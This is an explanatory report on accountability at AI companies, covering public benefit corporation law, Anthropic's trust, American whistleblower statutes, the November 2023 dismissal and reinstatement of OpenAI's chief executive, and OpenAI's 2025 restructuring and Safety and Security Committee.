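# Whistleblowing policies and independent boards at AI companies: what the evidence shows about accountability

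## How boards, charters and employee reports hold a company to account

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to serve the public as well as their investors, and have set up bodies and procedures to hold themselves to that promise. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust whose trustees elect most of its directors. Both companies also run internal reporting channels, such as hotlines and compliance teams, for workers who see wrongdoing or danger. These arrangements are meant to provide accountability, which means that someone outside the management team learns what it did, can judge it and can impose a consequence.

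Whether the arrangements can achieve that depends on company law and employment law, most of which legislators wrote with other industries in mind.

### Directors and the people who choose them

A company's board of directors oversees its managers. Directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve budgets and pay, and make the largest decisions, such as whether to sell the company. They seldom manage daily operations. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out.

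In a young company, a few investors often have the most influence among shareholders. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in risky start-ups, usually asks for board seats and preferred shares, a class of stock with extra rights. Firms that together hold most of the votes control the board, and through it the choice of chief executive. At NetScaler, a start-up the paper mentions, one venture firm ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%.

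Voting power can be separated from a claim on profits, though. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes two classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits. The trust holds one class, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company of the co-founders holds a single share of the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who buy ordinary shares get a claim on profits but very little say.

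Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests first (the duty of loyalty). In an ordinary company they owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and when a buyer offers cash for the whole business, their duty depends largely on the price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, rejecting it would have breached their duty even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

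Outside a sale of the company, courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. This is the main reason the power to elect directors matters more than a mission statement. For example, directors of a company devoted to the long-term benefit of humanity might disagree about whether to hold back a new model for six months of further testing. One could favor the delay because the tests might find a problem, while another could oppose it because a less careful rival would take the lead. Both could claim the mission in good faith, so the decision depends on who is on the board, and whoever can replace the directors can change it without changing the mission.

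A company can also change the wording of its stated purpose. In 2021, the purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the charter a company files with the state, included "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The current purpose is humanity's "long-term benefit". The change may make no practical difference, since it would be hard to name a decision that one wording permits and the other forbids.

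### The public benefit corporation

Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is an attempt to give such commitments legal force. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. A PBC board considering Musk's offer could therefore take into account more than the price.

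The form therefore permits directors to put something ahead of profit, but only weakly obliges them to do so. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if some sensible person could have approved the decision. A board that read the safety evidence, discussed it and then chose the revenue would very probably satisfy the duty.

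The directors also owe the public no duty under these provisions that the public can enforce in court. Someone injured by a hastily released model might sue over the injury, and OpenAI already faces several wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the injured person cannot sue the directors for balancing competing interests badly. Only shareholders can, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, an ordinary company has no such minimum for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

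How much harder it is to sue depends heavily on whether the company is listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Had it stayed private at that value, a suit would have required a 2 per cent stake, worth $30 billion, which only its largest backers could have held. Now $2 million in shares is enough, which puts a suit within reach of a small fund or a rich individual.

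That is a real gain in enforceability, but it has two limits. First, the board must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, so a plaintiff could just as well sue because the board gave too much weight to humanity's interests. Second, directors who lose may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages except in cases such as disloyalty and bad faith. If the directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance these interests counts as neither unless the charter says otherwise.

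A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and standards, then assesses the company against them. The company need not publish the result or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it. There is little experience of how these rules work under strain. The listed PBCs named in an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

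### Non-profit parents and purpose trusts

A different approach leaves the directors' duties roughly where they are and changes who appoints the directors.

A non-profit has no shareholders. It may earn money but may not pay profits out to owners, and its directors, who often choose their own successors, owe their duties to its stated purpose. If a non-profit controls a company, the people who pick the company's board answer to a charitable purpose instead of to investors, and no shareholders oversee them. The state attorney general usually enforces these duties and can investigate a charity and take it to court, which ordinary citizens generally cannot do. Non-profits must also file public documents with the federal tax authority every year. A PBC has no such duty, and Willison could compare Anthropic's old charters only because Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained copies from the State of Delaware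 and shared them.

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so Delaware allows its founding document to name enforcers who can go to court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, lists its enforcers as the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. It mentions no role for employees or the public. If the trustees neglected the mission, the parties entitled to object would be the company they are supposed to oversee and the investors whose interests they are supposed to balance.

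Still, unlike a PBC shareholder, trustees or a non-profit parent with the power to replace directors can act without a lawsuit. That makes the power valuable but also alarming to investors, which may be why it is so rare. Fortune describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on the danger of such arrangements. By Fortune's count, only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune calls the Ben & Jerry's arrangement a spectacular failure and says OpenAI's has melted down once. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they give little reason to think such arrangements work reliably.

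### Where directors get their information

The power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use to directors who do not know they have a reason to use it. Independent directors, who have no job at the company or other tie likely to sway them, work part-time and see the business mostly through papers and briefings that managers prepare. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Fan and Nguyen recount. Whether or not that charge was fair, every board depends on executives to be candid. Trustees have the same problem. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trustees can request information from the company, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. The trustees also have to know what information to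 request.

Whistleblowing is a worker's report of wrongdoing or danger, and it can take three routes: inside the company, to an authority such as a regulator, or to the public, usually through a journalist. An internal report is quick and keeps trade secrets within the company, but it may go to the person it accuses. An authority may be able to demand documents and impose penalties if the matter falls within its remit and its staff understand it. A public report can reach investors and legislators, but a newspaper cannot force the company to act, and the worker may face a claim for breach of confidence.

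AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) urges caution about reporting concerns internally. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports workers at AI companies. It points out that company lawyers, who often handle reports, act for the company, and that a reporting policy does not by itself give workers enforceable rights. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Retaliation is harm done to a worker because of a report, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. The figure shows that reporting internally does not guarantee a worker's safety, but it does not show that internal reporting is riskier than other routes. If about nine in ten reports are made internally, about nine in ten retaliation cases would involve internal reporters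 even if every route were equally risky.

### What American law protects

Most American private-sector employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, or none. A worker punished for a report therefore needs a statute that forbids that particular punishment. Three general statutes matter most for the AI companies.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers private and public employees in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. According to the text on FindLaw, it bars retaliation against an employee who discloses information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also bars company policies that prevent such disclosures. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. An employer who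 retaliates can owe the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies such as lost pay. The protected recipients do not include journalists. The section also does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI developer might try to classify much of what its safety staff know as trade secrets.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law passed after a wave of accounting scandals, applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities and to their contractors. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, handles complaints from workers who say they were punished for reporting wrongdoing. Its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2018) lists the subjects a protected report can cover: mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of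 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The act protects workers who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, even if they were mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and has 180 days to complain. A successful complaint can bring reinstatement and back pay with interest, according to an OSHA fact sheet.

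Anthropic's listing brought its staff within the act. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had gone public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listing can also indirectly protect reports about safety. If a company tells investors that it tests every model against its safety rules, an engineer who knows that it skipped the tests may reasonably believe that it is misleading shareholders. The engineer's report then concerns securities as well as safety. An engineer who only thinks that the tests are too weak cannot make that argument.

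The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards for people whose information leads the SEC to impose penalties, and it separately banned retaliation against whistleblowers. The Supreme Court decided whom that ban protects in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers had told senior management that a supervisor had removed internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley, and alleged that the company fired him for it. He never reported to the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Seven months after the alleged retaliation, he sued under Dodd-Frank, and lower courts let the claim proceed. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* describes the objections the justices rejected, including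 that auditors and lawyers, who often have to report internally first, would lose their protection. The Court answered that they are protected if they report to the SEC before the employer retaliates.

The ruling gives workers a reason to go to the SEC before telling their company, though companies want to hear of problems first. A worker who reports internally first has no Dodd-Frank protection until they also report to the SEC. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley still covers the internal report. At an unlisted company, a worker who tells only a manager about a fraud on investors will usually have neither federal statute to rely on, and in California would have to use section 1102.5 instead.

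### Dangerous but legal

All three statutes protect reports of suspected illegality. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's official notice to employees, adds unsafe working conditions, but that means danger to the company's own staff. A researcher might conclude that a model about to go on sale could help an amateur make a pathogen, yet the company may have broken no law. In that case, a researcher who warns a regulator has disclosed no violation, and these statutes offer little help.

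Existing laws show that legislators can protect people who report dangers. Bullock and Arnold (2025) collect several examples in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The law protects federal employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It also protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith, and Illinois has a similar rule for danger to the public. Bullock and Arnold were commenting on a draft that seemed to protect reports of danger only where the company had broken its own policies. They objected that a company could then reduce its exposure by having weaker policies, or none.

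The broader standard raises a worry because danger is a matter of judgment, whereas a court can check whether someone broke a law. An employee may sincerely believe there is a danger, be wrong, and reveal valuable secrets when reporting it. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government office to receive reports, which would protect the secrets but wouldn't prevent mistaken reports. California has since passed SB 53, in force from January 2026, which protects some AI workers who report certain grave dangers.

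In the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals, accountability depends on who learns of a problem, who has the power to decide what to do about it, and who can enforce the rule if the people with that power ignore it. Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. Employees may have an excellent hotline for warning directors, but investors may be able to replace those directors within days. Trustees with every legal power over a board may also never hear the warning.

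## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and loses, November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, two of OpenAI's most senior people made serious complaints to the board about the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to act on the complaints, and it dismissed him on Friday, November 17. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

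Much of the detail became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing AI business, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of 2023 was true. The witnesses testified under oath, but several had interests of their own. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Sutskever, the former chief scientist, had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and Greg Brockman, its president, one worth about $30 billion. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, now runs a rival company. Shivon Zilis, a former director, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

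### A board of six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money, capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by the time of the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), but it had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

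Three of the six directors worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them.

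Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, before the trial. In the partial *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but hadn't planned it, because it was not feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened only after several directors, including Zilis, left during 2023. The bylaws had always allowed the board to dismiss Altman, but for most of that year Sutskever did not think enough directors would vote to do it.

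### What Sutskever and Murati reported

Murati had complained to Altman first. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly, since she kept hearing them from others. A year later her complaints reached the directors through Sutskever and through her own conversations with them.

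Toner testified that the directors' decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). After some discussions, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

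The internal reporting worked up to a point. People who knew the company took their accusations against the chief executive to directors who did not work there, and he could not stop them.

The evidence in Sutskever's memo was weaker than it may have looked. He testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. She was also his source for the claim that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another executive, and Sutskever passed it on to the board without ever checking it with Lightcap. One section of the memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", but Sutskever did not speak to Diane Yoon, who, according to the memo, had been in meetings between Murati and Altman. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, but recalled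 no discussion of doing so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

Much of what Sutskever told the directors had come from Murati, but directors who hear the same thing from two top executives will naturally treat one as confirming the other. Sutskever has since said that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". This does not make the complaints false, and Murati stood by hers under oath, testifying that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported.

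### What the directors had seen for themselves

The directors did not rely entirely on the two executives. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. Toner said she learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to a Business Insider account quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Zilis testified that the entire board had raised concerns about the lack of communication. Her ties to Musk are a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but on this point it matches Toner's account.

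Boards don't usually approve individual products, but OpenAI's board existed to make sure that the company's technology was safe and beneficial, which is hard to do without knowing about a product. Toner also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review potentially risky models before release. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. McCauley testified that the non-profit structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra's report on the following day of testimony.

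The most specific dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided no review was necessary. She then asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, and his account did not match Altman's. But she said she made sure the model went through the safety board, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, admitted he did not know whether the review took place.

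Toner and Murati could both be right if the review came after the release, though neither is reported as saying so. They agree that Altman said no review was needed. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, testified that a board cannot accept a false statement of that kind even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that the facts were as Musk's lawyers described them.

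Altman told the jury that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Murati testified that her issue with Altman was "Sam creating chaos", not safety, and that her criticisms were "completely management related". This complicates the view that the dismissal was a fight over safety. Still, her clearest example of his saying different things to different people concerned a safety review. Misleading colleagues about such a review is both a management problem and a safety problem, so the two descriptions of the dispute overlap.

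Altman also had a complaint about the board. In October 2023, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of the company's safeguards. Altman told her he was concerned about its content. Sutskever recalled that the paper praised Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He and Altman discussed whether Toner should leave, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. If someone friendlier to Altman had taken her seat, the four votes against him would have become three. That may help explain why the directors moved so fast, although Sutskever attributed their haste to inexperience.

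### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document firing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call on Friday. In its public statement, the board accused him of a lack of candor but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but kept him as the company's president, and he resigned the same day. Fan and Nguyen recount Brockman's claim that Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance.

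Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but they felt very strongly. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but his own answer at the time was "definitely" no.

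Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the other directors were far more supportive and Toner seemed the most supportive. In a public correction quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. The talks ended quickly because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles raised by Anthropic.

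Murati had begun trying to rehire Altman. On Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. In a statement that day, they said Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The statement went a little further than Friday's but gave no example. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

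Text messages shown at the trial indicate that Altman was working closely with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new arrangement. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected it and had told D'Angelo they needed to prepare for "plan b". At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, adding that Nadella and others were anxious, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

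On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there, and offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. The same day, OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had until recently been an OpenAI director.

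At least nine in ten employees signed the letter by all three counts, which differ partly because people kept signing. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700 employees on the day the letter appeared. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, gives more than 700 out of about 770, and Field gives more than 750 within days.

Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in ousting Altman and would quit unless the board resigned. At the trial, he said he had been trying to save the company from destruction.

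Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

The three independent directors could still legally have held out. With Altman and Brockman gone from the board, they held three of the four remaining seats, enough to outvote Sutskever, who now opposed them, and neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote them out. But they settled, and late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three: Taylor as chair, the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who stayed on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

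The settlement was only a partial victory for Altman, because he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first and the new directors promised an independent review. OpenAI announced on November 29 that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, but Microsoft's influence may have been greater than that role suggests. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined the board. He described this input as suggestions.

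### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management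 problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI.

WilmerHale concluded that the statement of November 17 "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors had given their real reasons. The summary does not cover whether those reasons were correct, so readers cannot tell from it whether Altman had been less than candid, or about what. It does not mention GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT's launch or Sutskever's memo.

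OpenAI did not publish the full findings, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Former employees could not easily provide the missing details, because many had signed exit agreements that barred them from criticizing the company.

Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and the staff letter demanding his return had proposed Taylor by name. When the review ended, they recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and the board gave him a seat again. This doesn't show that they were biased, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. But a committee in their position had reason to want the matter closed, and the published summary has too little detail for outsiders to check its conclusions.

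WilmerHale's finding about safety is probably narrower than it sounds. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about safety risks, and that her worries grew after the release of GPT-4 Turbo. The directors may not have feared that model in particular but still concluded that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about the next one. WilmerHale could fairly call that a loss of trust, but it was also a safety concern for a board whose job was to oversee dangerous technology.

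### Why the legal power was not enough

Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and thinks the directors botched it. A good deal of evidence supports him. Sutskever still defends his reasons, but said the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced and took legal advice that "wasn't very good". On this view, there was nothing wrong with OpenAI's structure, and more experienced directors would have interviewed the witnesses, prepared a public explanation and warned Microsoft.

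A longer inquiry would surely have helped, but it would also have been harder to keep secret. Each extra interview made it more likely that Altman would find out, and Sutskever believed that Altman would then put a stop to it. Altman also had an ally on the board, Brockman, and had already discussed Toner's departure with Sutskever.

The directors' worst mistake was probably making Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever, however, testified that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless she was willing to discuss his removal without wanting it. Toner complained that Murati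 never told her staff how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Toner, quoted by Field, said Murati was waiting to see how "the wind would blow" and failed to grasp "that she was the wind". Without Murati's support, the directors had nobody inside the company to explain to employees why Altman had to be removed.

The rival explanation is that money would have made the board's power unusable however well the directors behaved. The pending share sale gave many employees a direct interest in undoing the dismissal. It is hard to say how much this mattered. Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing his equity, Murati has always said she was trying to stop the company from falling apart, and employees complained in their letter about the directors' competence. But people can sincerely believe a company should survive while also owning part of it.

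Microsoft's offer seems to have mattered more. A threat by hundreds of employees to resign is usually weak, because most of them would lose their income and have no new employer ready to take them all. Microsoft offered them jobs alongside their colleagues and their chief executive. The offer also weakened the directors' case for standing firm. Toner's remark about destroying the company makes some sense if closing OpenAI would have stopped work that the board thought dangerous, but Microsoft already had rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. If the staff had moved there too, they could have continued much the same work at a company with no charitable board above it, and OpenAI's directors would have had little or no control over what they did.

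The handling of the dismissal therefore can't be the only reason the board lost. A better explanation might have persuaded some employees to stay, perhaps enough to save the decision, though one case can't show how many. Even so, no bylaw could change the directors' dependence on staff who could leave and an investor willing to hire them.

Toner and McCauley argued more broadly, in The Economist in May 2024, that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to regulate AI companies. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they themselves had found him forthcoming. Taylor said the same of Altman at the trial, calling him "forthright with me and the other board members".

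The reply addresses the charge against Altman better than the argument about governance. Even if Altman is candid with the present board, that does not show that its members could dismiss him if he stopped being candid. But Toner and McCauley are generalizing from a dismissal they helped mishandle, and they have an interest in blaming the structure. Their argument would be stronger if a well-prepared board had failed in the same way. Still, directors elsewhere would be unwise to assume that better preparation alone would have saved OpenAI's board.

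Some employees worried about the old directors' replacements. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she was concerned they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The three directors who joined with Altman in March 2024 had mostly led large organizations: the Gates Foundation, Sony's entertainment business and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The new board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

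Fan and Nguyen also blame the structure. They argue that pairing a non-profit with a for-profit company led to friction on OpenAI's board and then to what they call a management coup. But they propose a different remedy, which is to amend corporate law so that every AI start-up must have a safety committee on its board. A legal requirement has an advantage over a founder's promise because a company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

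Such a committee might well have helped directors get information. If a few directors had been responsible for safety and had seen the Deployment Safety Board's records, they would have known whether GPT-4 Turbo had passed a review without having to piece the answer together from Murati's screenshots. The proposal would have helped much less with enforcement, because OpenAI's directors already had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and committee members who used it would have faced the same letter from the staff and the same offer from Microsoft. OpenAI created its own safety committee in 2024, though no law required it to.

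## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after agreeing to take Altman back, and he was one of its first members. When the board reorganized the committee that September, Altman left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had recently become a director, took over as chair. OpenAI has not published the September 15, 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

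OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had wider powers, but pressure from staff and investors led them to reinstate him. Since October 2025, the committee's powers have also been part of agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court, and the company's staff and investors cannot replace them.

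### How the non-profit kept control

The agreements grew out of OpenAI's December 2024 proposal to end the non-profit's control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff that campaigned against the plan, describes it in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). A public benefit corporation would have run the business, while the non-profit would have become a minority shareholder and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science.

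The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change course, and in May 2025 it announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

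The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

In return, the non-profit lost its claim on very large profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that under the old rules, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the non-profit. The Foundation now has a warrant instead, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could affect the committee's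 decisions about releases.

### What the agreements require

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, amend its governance guidelines or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

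Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain argues that this weakens the Foundation, because investors could remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The danger looks modest for now. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it, and the Foundation would then choose the successor. Still, investors have more power over the board than they did in 2023, when they had no vote on directors.

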